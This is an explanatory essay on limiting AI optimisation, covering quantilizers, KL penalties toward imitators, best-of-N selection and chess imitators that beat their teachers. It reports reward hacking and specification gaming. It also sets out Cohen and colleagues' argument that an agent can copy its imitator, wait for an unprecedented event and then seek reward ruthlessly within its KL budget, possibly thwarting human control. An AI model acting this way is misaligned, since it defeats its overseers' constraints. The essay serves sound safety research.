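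Part of this collapse follows from the design, because an agent had to recover every missing fact to pass. An agent that found each of four facts 61% of the time, independently, would find all four in about 14% of attempts. The GPT models also rarely detected that anything was missing, and confidently filled the gap with a guess. Claude Opus 4.6 detected missing information more often, but in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its answer anyway.

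Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of missing facts it had uncovered. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks, and one trained only on programming tasks improved on database tasks, so the training taught something more general than which database columns tend to be ambiguous. But calculating the reward required a complete list of the missing facts. The researchers had one because they had removed the facts themselves, and no one could make such a list for a catastrophe that nobody has foreseen.

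## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better ordinary actions

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions a person might ordinarily take, keeps the best few per cent and picks one at random. It needs only a description of what the mentor usually does, whereas an agent that asks for help needs a mentor who can answer before it acts.

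The description is a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action, for instance how often people would take it in that situation. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, using its designers' imperfect measure of success. It takes actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to *q*, then picks one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities.

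Suppose a server is running out of disk space and *q* is 0.1.

| Action | Expected utility | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the backups | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Compress old logs | 80 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| Delete temporary files | 60 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| Ask users to tidy up | 30 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two best actions have a combined base probability of 0.04, so the agent takes the other 0.06 from the third. Dividing these probabilities by 0.1 gives the last column. An agent that maximised utility would wipe the backups every time. The mentor wipes them once in a thousand times, and the quantilizer once in a hundred. With *q* = 1 the agent is a plain imitator, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the mentor might take.

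### A limit on harms nobody has named

Write D(*a*) for the base probability of an action and Q(*a*) for the quantilizer's. Because the agent gets Q by dividing parts of D by *q*, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely:

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the utility measure leaves out. It can be any function at all, provided it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

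Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ D(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The agent's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of sampling an action from the base distribution. If *c* is 1 for actions that cause a given disaster and 0 for the rest, the same bound applies to the disaster's probability. With *q* = 0.01, a disaster that the mentor would cause one time in a million has at most a one in ten thousand chance.

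Nobody has to write down *c* or know what it measures. MIRI gives the example of a system built to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. Its designers may never think to forbid that, but people hardly ever attempt it, so its base probability is tiny and the quantilizer can't raise it by more than the fixed factor. The limit falls in direct proportion as the mentor's own risk falls. For Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, it falls only with the cube of a logarithm, but that imitator has to learn how the mentor behaves, while a quantilizer is given this information at the start.

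Quantilizing is also optimal if designers insist on the factor of 1/*q* for *every* possible harm. Any single action could be the only harmful one, so a rule that satisfies them must keep each action's probability within 1/*q* times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the most utility under that cap by giving the best action its full allowance, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. Designers who know something about the harm can do better. In the server example, a ban on wiping backups would remove that risk with almost no loss of utility.

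### Many choices in a row

The limit applies only to a single choice. The administrator described earlier would take each of three steps one time in a hundred, and so would destroy the company's data one time in a million. If each step ranks first when its turn comes, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes each with probability 0.01/0.01 = 1. The factor of 100 applies three times, which raises the probability of losing the data from one in a million to 1.

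If each choice does its own separate harm, the factor of 1/*q* doesn't multiply across choices, so the expected total harm over a thousand choices is still at most 1/*q* times the mentor's. But an agent with a one in ten thousand risk of disaster per choice has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 choices, compared with about 1% for a mentor whose risk is one in a million. The factor does multiply when the harm depends on a combination of actions, which is the kind of harm Cohen and Hutter thought an overseer would miss.

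An agent could instead quantilize once, over complete plans. The administrator's fatal sequence would then have at most a one in ten thousand chance of being chosen. But this gives up most of the benefit on long tasks. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin at every step and only heads earns a reward. The best 1% of 100-flip sequences contain about 63% heads on average, but the best 1% of 10,000-flip sequences contain only about 51.3%. An agent that quantilized each flip with *q* = 0.5 would get heads every time, but the upper bound on its risk would double with every flip.

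### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has inspected the apples. But designers need to know that disasters are rare among ordinary actions. If ordinary behaviour ends in disaster 1% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has no useful limit on its risk, because all the actions it chooses from could be disastrous. To be 95% confident that a mentor's disaster rate is below one in a million, designers would have to watch about three million independent actions without seeing a disaster.

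Quantilizers still tend to seek power if they treat all possible actions as equally ordinary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with this uniform base distribution, along with other decision rules. Roughly, if most possible outcomes require the agent to stay switched on, then for most goals the top 1% of outcomes will mainly require it too.

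In practice the base distribution would probably be a learned imitation of people, which introduces a new error. Cohen and colleagues describe quantilizing as closely related to KL limits, a softer version of the same idea. They point out that a Bayesian imitator in a novel situation must assign some probability to actions the mentor would never take. If it gives one of them a probability of 0.001, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take that action one time in ten, even though the limit based on the real mentor would be zero.

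A quantilizer might also build something less careful than itself. MIRI suggests that it would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so were bizarre under the base distribution. This protection is doubtful when the base distribution describes software engineers, who routinely write and run optimising programs. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

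### Rare cures and rare disasters

The cap applies to good plans as well as bad ones. Suppose a person's ordinary behaviour would produce a working cure for some disease one time in a billion. Even if the cure ranks first, an agent with *q* = 0.01 chooses it only one time in ten million. To have an even chance of choosing the cure, the agent needs a *q* of two in a billion. The upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 500, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. A quantilizer is therefore useful for tasks that people already sometimes do fairly well.

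The theory doesn't determine *q*. *When to use quantilization* reports Kosoy's observation that varying *q* traces out the best available trade-offs between utility and guaranteed safety, but someone still has to pick one. A designer who doesn't know the mentor's true disaster rate can't work out how risky a given *q* is. The likely result, described in *Embedded Agency*, is that lowering *q* appears to improve performance while adding unnoticed risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

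### Games with the wrong score

The derivation above required *c* never to be negative. This matters because ordinary behaviour can have hidden benefits that offset its hidden harms. Suppose human runs of some task have a hidden benefit of 5 nine times in ten and a hidden harm of 55 one time in ten. On average they lose only 1. If the harmful tenth gets the best scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 loses 55 every time.

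*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when this problem spoils the guarantee. If the demonstrations lose at most *k* on average in ways the score leaves out, and no hidden benefit exceeds *c*, a quantilizer's hidden loss is at most *k*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With the numbers above, this bound is 10 + 45 = 55, so the example is the worst case. Under these conditions, some quantilizer offers the best guarantee available. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits have none, either plain imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

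Carey then tested quantilization in three games, each with a faulty score. The program ranked recorded human runs by that score and learned to imitate the top fraction.

- In Mountain Car, where a car sits between two hills, the score was the car's distance to the right. A reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, where a simulated robot should move forward, the score was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. The learner leaned and fell over.
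- In Video Pinball, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. Carey counted this as cheating and subtracted a penalty for it.

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner in all three games. Carey claims in the abstract that they beat the baselines in general, but plain imitation did somewhat better in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantilizer clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, with *q* = 0.01. The result in Video Pinball was weak even though it was the only game with a theoretical guarantee. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of its 380 recorded runs is about four runs, compared with 38 for Hopper. A clone trained on four runs is also a poor approximation of a quantilizer, so the 1/*q* limit doesn't apply to it.

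### Rewards that are false in a few places

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses the same idea without a mentor. Its agent sees false rewards in a few states, as a cleaning robot would if its reward sensor short-circuited in the shower and reported the maximum reward. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

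Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt and at least 3.2% of all states have an observed reward above 0.968. At most one in 32 of those high-reward states can be corrupt, so an agent that chooses among them at random has at least a 96.8% chance of picking an uncorrupted state, where its true reward is at least 0.968. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 out of 1. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises its observed reward can get almost no true reward.

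Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and up to four goal tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. With four goals, an ordinary learner settled on the false tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. With one goal, the quantilizing agent should have chosen between the goal and the false tile with equal probability, averaging about 0.45 at each of the three thresholds tested, but it averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. The reason is unclear, but chance can't explain so large a gap over 100 runs, so the program probably didn't follow the definition of a quantilizer.

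It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or states. If a hundred actions lead to the shower and one leads to the robot's real task, choosing among them at random will take it to the shower almost every time. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent choose at random among states instead. Their result is of little use for catastrophes, however, because it assumes that the agent can never get stuck in a trap. An agent that has to visit every state before it decides would enter the catastrophic ones too, to observe their rewards.

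### The best of *N* answers

The easiest way to build something like a quantilizer is to draw *N* actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the *N* draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most *N* times its base probability. Taking the best of 100 draws therefore obeys the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, though it chooses slightly worse actions on average. Smaller values of *q* soon require too much computation, since one in a billion would take about a billion draws. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* judges the amount of computation high for the advantage gained. A trained quantilizer might need less, but how to train one is an open problem, according to a reply in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

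Most of the evidence about language models concerns best-of-*N*, a relative of Taylor's proposal, because developers already use it widely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection on an imperfect score gets stricter, true quality first rises and then falls. It also proves that a broad class of selection methods must follow this pattern, though developers can avoid the fall by stopping at the right strictness.

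Robots have the same problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a program chose among 75 candidate actions using learned scores for safety and for success at the task. The more candidates it had, the more it favoured those with inflated scores. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, could reduce the problem, but if the odds were too even, the program wasted useful information in the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* similarly finds that some earlier remedies that keep a model close to its base model are too conservative to benefit from extra computation.

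Sriraman and Block (2026) give the closest recent method to Taylor's cap in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They penalise a selection rule for any probability it gives an answer beyond *M* times the base model's. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M* would never incur this penalty. They prove that, with the penalty properly tuned, performance does not decay as *N* grows. But they measure performance by how often a judge would prefer the chosen answer to one from the base model. This measure counts a ruinous answer as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy one.

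## Reward-seeking held close to an imitator by a KL limit

A quantilizer caps how much likelier each action can become. Developers of language models have mostly used a looser rule, the KL penalty for straying from a base policy that predicts human text. The reward is typically a score from a second network that has learned to rate answers as people would. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a model that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the scorer's errors. Training therefore maximises

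E[reward] − β × KL(agent‖base policy),

where β sets the price of departing from the base policy.

The best policy under this objective is the base policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as an update by Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

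Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing an answer that fools the scorer into giving it 1, and every other answer scores 0. With β = 0.1, training multiplies that chance by e¹⁰, to about 1 in 45,000. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and after rescaling the model gives the trick answer about a third of the time. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that an answer the base model could never give stays impossible at any β.

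### Who still uses the penalty

Some cutting-edge language models are now trained for reward without a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all such models were trained with one. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, read the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that four had removed the KL term. TRL, a widely used training library, now sets the term to zero by default. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removal common practice and reports that it caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also had no KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the term but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better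 for mathematics.

Much of this newer training uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, so there is no learned scorer to fool. The penalty also holds back a model that needs to reason in ways its base policy rarely would. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained without the penalty did better on a test of visual mathematics but worse on general benchmarks, because it forgot things it had known. Setting β to zero removes the base policy from the objective, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so dropping the KL limit does not fix whatever is wrong with it.

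### What a limit of *b* nats buys

Suppose that designers set a firm limit of *b* nats on KL(agent‖base policy) over a whole run. Let some event have probability *p*₀ under the base policy and *p* under the agent. If we ignore everything about a run except whether the event happens, the divergence can only shrink, so

*b* ≥ *p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)).

The terms *p* ln *p* and (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) never add up to less than −ln 2, and the part containing 1 − *p*₀ is never negative. That leaves *b* ≥ *p* ln(1/*p*₀) − ln 2, or

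*p* ≤ (*b* + ln 2)/ln(1/*p*₀).

| Limit | One-in-a-million event | One-in-a-billion event | One-in-a-trillion event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 27% | 21% |
| 10 nats | 77% | 52% | 39% |
| 20 nats | no limit | 99.9% | 75% |

These figures are upper bounds, but an agent can get close to them. With a KL limit of 20 nats, it can make a one-in-a-billion event happen about 97% of the time.

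The protection is weak because the divergence is an average. An agent can copy the base policy in most runs, which adds almost nothing to the divergence, and depart from it sharply in the rest. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is never more than 4.6 nats from its base distribution, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to at most one in ten million. An agent that only has to stay within 4.6 nats can make the same event happen a quarter of the time.

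A limit of ten nats is loose enough for an agent to pick the best of about 60,000 answers from the base model. Developers also tend to watch the divergence per token (a word or piece of a word), which makes a large total easy to miss. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

The main attraction of a KL limit is that no finite limit lets the agent do something the base policy would never do. Other measures of distance lack this property. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If the base policy perfectly copies an administrator who would never wipe the backups, a total variation limit of 0.05 still lets the agent wipe them almost 5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are best for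 its reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the mentor.

### Close to the copy, far from the mentor

A base policy learned by imitation rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the administrator would never wipe the backups, but her imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. KL(mentor‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats, and an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has KL(agent‖imitator) = 0, yet KL(agent‖mentor) is infinite. If the agent also has a reason to wipe the backups, a limit of one nat on KL(agent‖imitator) lets it raise the probability from 0.5% to 30%.

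More observation would shrink the 0.005, but more data doesn't make such errors too small to exploit. Cohen and colleagues explain why with the main theorem of their paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

### After something new happens

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator whose models of the mentor include every policy that a program can compute or approximate from below. A model's prior weight halves for each extra bit in its program. This scheme, *Solomonoff induction*, is uncomputable, but theorists use it to represent extremely careful and open-minded prediction. The imitator observes trusted people acting for a while, and then an agent takes over and seeks reward under a KL limit that covers all its remaining actions.

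Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Pick any value below the best the agent could achieve by its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy exceeds it while diverging from the imitator by less than

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(*u*) + *d* bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and U is the agent's utility function, which could be the sum of its rewards. The number *u* sets how high the program aims, and *d* is a constant that covers the code for planning. A bit is about 0.69 nats. The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 where its proof multiplies, so the proof gives this tighter figure. The formula doesn't depend on the mentor's character, so it applies even if she is very virtuous.

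The term K(*u*) is the hardest to interpret, because *u* is the target value multiplied by the probability that the agent's predictive model gave to the history so far. This product could be hard to write down concisely. But the target can vary, so one can lower the target slightly to make *u* a simple number, which gives up a little reward.

The proof takes any program that models the mentor and adds an instruction to stop modelling her once E has happened and search instead for a policy that earns more than the target. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can change the ratio of their weights. Every model of the mentor has a modified version like this, so the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight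 when E happens. From then on they all predict the same reward-seeking policy, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's is therefore at most Δ ln 2, and so is the KL divergence, which is the average of that logarithm.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could never rule out that an unprecedented event would end all reward, and that uncertainty protected people from the agent. Here, a similar uncertainty helps the agent. The imitator can never rule out that an unprecedented event will turn the mentor into a ruthless reward-seeker, so after such an event the agent can seek reward ruthlessly and still stay within the KL limit.

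If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give this transformation a probability of about one in a billion. The agent could switch to reward-seeking for certain with a KL divergence of at most 21 nats, or in about 6% of runs with a limit of 1 nat. The switch adds to the divergence only once. After a few reward-seeking actions, the ordinary models have predicted badly and lost their weight, so the imitator also gives further reward-seeking a high probability. The agent can therefore copy the imitator for years without using any of the limit, wait for a simple event that has never happened before, and use the whole limit then.

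How worrying this is depends on what an agent must do to get near-maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues suppose that a sufficiently capable agent can get it permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward.

It also depends on *d*. Cohen and colleagues call this constant small, because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 100 characters of code take 800 bits, or about 550 nats. If Δ is that large, the theorem does not show that a lifetime limit of 20 nats would fail. The limit might still fail, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence the agent needs. The more robust conclusion is that the divergence needed does not depend on how long the agent goes on seeking reward afterwards. If designers let the total limit grow with the length of the run, it will eventually exceed any fixed amount. At 0.01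 nats per token, it reaches 550 nats after 55,000 tokens.

### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data does not appear in the formula. It matters only through K(E), because fewer simple events remain unprecedented as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event from your past month with the simplest one from your second month of life.

Simple new events never run out, though, because every step has a new number. Writing down the number of step *T* takes about log₂ *T* bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. If the mentor's record becomes a thousand times longer, the description of the next step gets only about ten bits longer, which adds seven nats to the bound. The bound may be even smaller for an agent that can wait, because some later steps, such as the billionth, have much shorter descriptions than their neighbours.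 Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time even though their developers have enormous datasets. More data makes an imitator better in ordinary situations, but the agent can choose to wait for unusual ones.

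### A teacher who says nothing

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. They set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent, which started from Mixtral's predictions, wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

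An ordinary penalty per token worked badly. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a larger penalty the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. They raised the budget gradually during training, to 20 nats for three agents and 10 nats for four. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

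The agents learned to earn this reward by saying nothing, though a teacher could presumably also earn it by being encouraging. If the student also says nothing, the classifier counts the empty reply as neutral and gives it 0.5, and because empty lines use few tokens, many of them fit into one conversation. The agent with 20 nats used much of its KL budget early on to establish the silence. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The agent also used some of its budget to switch from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies. The agent with 10 nats didn't have enough budget to change the spacing. It used nearly all of its budget trying to keep the conversation empty and was only moderately successful.

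When the conversation was doubled to 512 tokens with the same KL budget, the teacher's share of empty lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. This happened even though doubling the length halves the divergence per token, which might be expected to make the teacher look more normal.

Cohen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. When asked which teacher was more complex or unpredictable, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 96% of the time.

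This is good evidence for part of the argument. A real predictive model did allow a simple, strange pattern of behaviour, and a reward-seeker found it and kept to it with only a small, one-time increase in KL divergence. The experiment doesn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are *generally* simple. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it is simple for reasons other than its high reward. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and their condescending silence wasn't catastrophic.

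There was also no mentor to compare the agents with. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent was more than 10 nats from real teachers (e¹⁰ is about 22,000) while staying within 10 nats of their imitator. Nobody counted such conversations, but the estimate sounds right for classrooms. It is less certain for the text Mixtral learned from, which may well include broken transcripts.

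### Don't do anything I mightn't do

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the base policy with the cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. They summarise the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The proof takes one line. If the true model of the mentor is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every action

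ln(agent/imitator) ≥ ln(agent/mentor),

and averaging over the agent's actions gives KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖mentor). An agent within *b* nats of this imitator is therefore within *b* nats of the mentor. The twins in the earlier proof can no longer help the agent, because adding a model to the list can lower the probability of an action but never raise it. If the mentor would never do something, the agent won't either. All this depends on a threshold α low enough to keep the true model on the list.

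A drawback is that the agent may be unable to act. In the earlier example with two actions, the lowest probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, so any way of choosing between the actions uses at least ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats, of the KL budget. A few disagreements like this would use up a small budget. If the models agree on no action at all, any choice would require an infinite budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to choose, ideally asking the mentor instead. Designers can give unfinished runs a utility of zero, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows.

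No one knows a tractable way to build or approximate such an imitator. An ensemble of networks might be a step towards it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. They hope for "decently-superhuman" performance and accept that the KL limit could rule out anything better.

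The repair also doesn't change how much a KL limit permits. If the mentor would cause a disaster one time in a billion, an agent kept within 20 nats of her can still cause it nearly every time. The limit gives real protection only if it is tight or if the mentor would *never* cause the disaster.

### Replies and later evidence

On the forum LessWrong, one reader discussing the work by Cohen and colleagues objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. The reader argued that you then need a more direct definition of good and bad. This fairly describes the limits of staying close to a mentor, but designers turned to a mentor because they lacked such a definition.

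Another reader doubted that imitation was the main weakness, since if you can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, you can probably extrapolate what normal behaviour would be there too. The reply was that rewards may generalise further than behaviour. Someone might gladly reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if it took some steps they would never have taken themselves. Some good ends can only be reached by abnormal means, and a KL limit discourages those means whether or not they are dangerous.

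A third comment compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. It suggested checking whether an agent's output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A contributor to *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* had a similar intuition that the KL term mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is that it should cheat. The silent teacher fits this fairly well, since one empty line is unremarkable and only the whole transcript shows that something has gone wrong.

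*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes another departure that incurs only a small KL penalty. Its model earns reward when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The KL penalty adds up over tokens, and the answer takes up only a few of them, so the model can collapse onto a single answer while leaving its long chain of reasoning almost unchanged.

Cohen and colleagues recount a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models on a proxy reward while tracking the "real" reward that the proxy imitated. As the models moved further from the base policy, the real reward followed a roughly quadratic curve, rising and then falling. Even with a KL penalty, a model may end up worse than it began. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that had to move to a target viewpoint succeeded 24.8% of the time before one form of reward training. After training, it succeeded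 15.0% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 0.05, and 9.4% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.01.

Some developers now reset the reference point during training, periodically replacing the base policy with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than weakening the penalty from the start. Resets may well produce better summaries, which was the task in some of the paper's tests. But after each reset, the penalty measures distance from a model already trained for reward, so the distance from the original base policy can keep growing. If every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds at β = 0.5 end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.05, the setting at which the one-in-a-billion trick answer came up a third of the time.

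## Chess and language-model experiments in which imitators depart from their examples

A KL limit keeps an agent close to an imitator, which helps only if the imitator behaves like the mentor. The theorems that compare imitator and mentor assume either that the class of models contains the mentor or that the tests resemble the training data. Often neither assumption holds for trained neural networks. In experiments, some networks have become more skilful than the people they copied, and others have behaved far worse than their examples.

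### Chess networks that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess by predicting the next character in written records of human games. They kept only games from the online server Lichess between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks never saw a board, the rules or anyone's rating, and training did not reward them for winning.

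Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. A network lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That is a large gain for the network capped at 1000, since a player rated 1500 can expect to score about 95% against a player rated 1000. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

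The networks beat their teachers only when a setting called *temperature* was low. At temperature 1, a network plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. At temperatures near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, because it is in effect choosing by a vote of the players, and no single blunder is as popular.

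Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its teachers, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, it can beat even a single teacher who usually plays the best move and otherwise picks at random. It can also beat a group of teachers who are each expert in different positions and guess in the rest.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably and then blundering at a crucial moment.

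A vote doesn't help when most voters make the same mistake, so if 60% of players fall into a trap, the low-temperature network falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network failed at 1500 because the players' moves varied too little. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied less in the data capped at 1500 than in the other two sets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes them. This is hard to confirm with only three caps to compare. A fairly small network that isn't given the board position may also struggle to get past 1500, whoever it learns from.

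Lowering the temperature has mixed effects on safety. If a surgeon's hand slips once in a million operations, a low-temperature imitator would not copy the slip. But it would make common mistakes every time, and it would remove variation that may matter. Suppose one of the travel agent's clients wants a starred restaurant on two nights in three. A low-temperature imitator would recommend one every night. Each starred night is 1.5 times as likely under "always a star" as under the right proportion, so the client would leave after the twelfth night.

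### How high is the ceiling?

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source. They say that imitators that outperform people typically do so by carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. The chess networks fit this description. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their result shows errors being removed and is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert.

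Leike and colleagues add that an imitator may miss much of what makes an expert good. An expert might solve a problem by noticing an analogy with a quite different one, and her actions would show little of that insight. They therefore doubt that imitation will compete with other methods in the long run, though they think imitators could be useful research assistants.

Language models learn from the writing of many people, so it is harder to say whom they imitate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts what would appear in a situation the user describes. A user could describe a research group starting a project and ask for its results a year later. The answer might be better than anything one person could write, because the model can in principle predict anything that some conceivable group of humans would produce.

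If the user asks for something beyond the ability of any human group, the most plausible author is an AI. The model will then predict what that AI would write, and the AI might be malign. Hubinger and colleagues therefore apply the ceiling to what people can *safely* get from a predictor, which may be capable of more. They also advise against requesting more than the model can deliver, because a more impressive request makes an AI author more likely even if the answer gets no better. Users could make increasingly demanding requests until the answers stop improving.

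#### What reward adds

Researchers disagree about how much ability language models gain from the reward stage of their training. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If a base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reward training might raise the success rate on a single attempt to 80% without enabling the model to solve any new problems within 256 attempts. In that case, the training has mainly made an existing ability reliable.

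*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) recounts a study that often found this pattern after standard training on problems with checkable answers. Given many attempts, the model sometimes solved fewer problems than it had before training. A problem that the model never solves earns no reward, so standard training can't teach it the solution. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites similar evidence that reward training may mostly activate abilities already present in the base model. But the 2026 paper argues that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model past this limit, so the limit may come from the standard method rather than from reward training in general. It is still unclear how much each training stage contributes to the strongest models' abilities.

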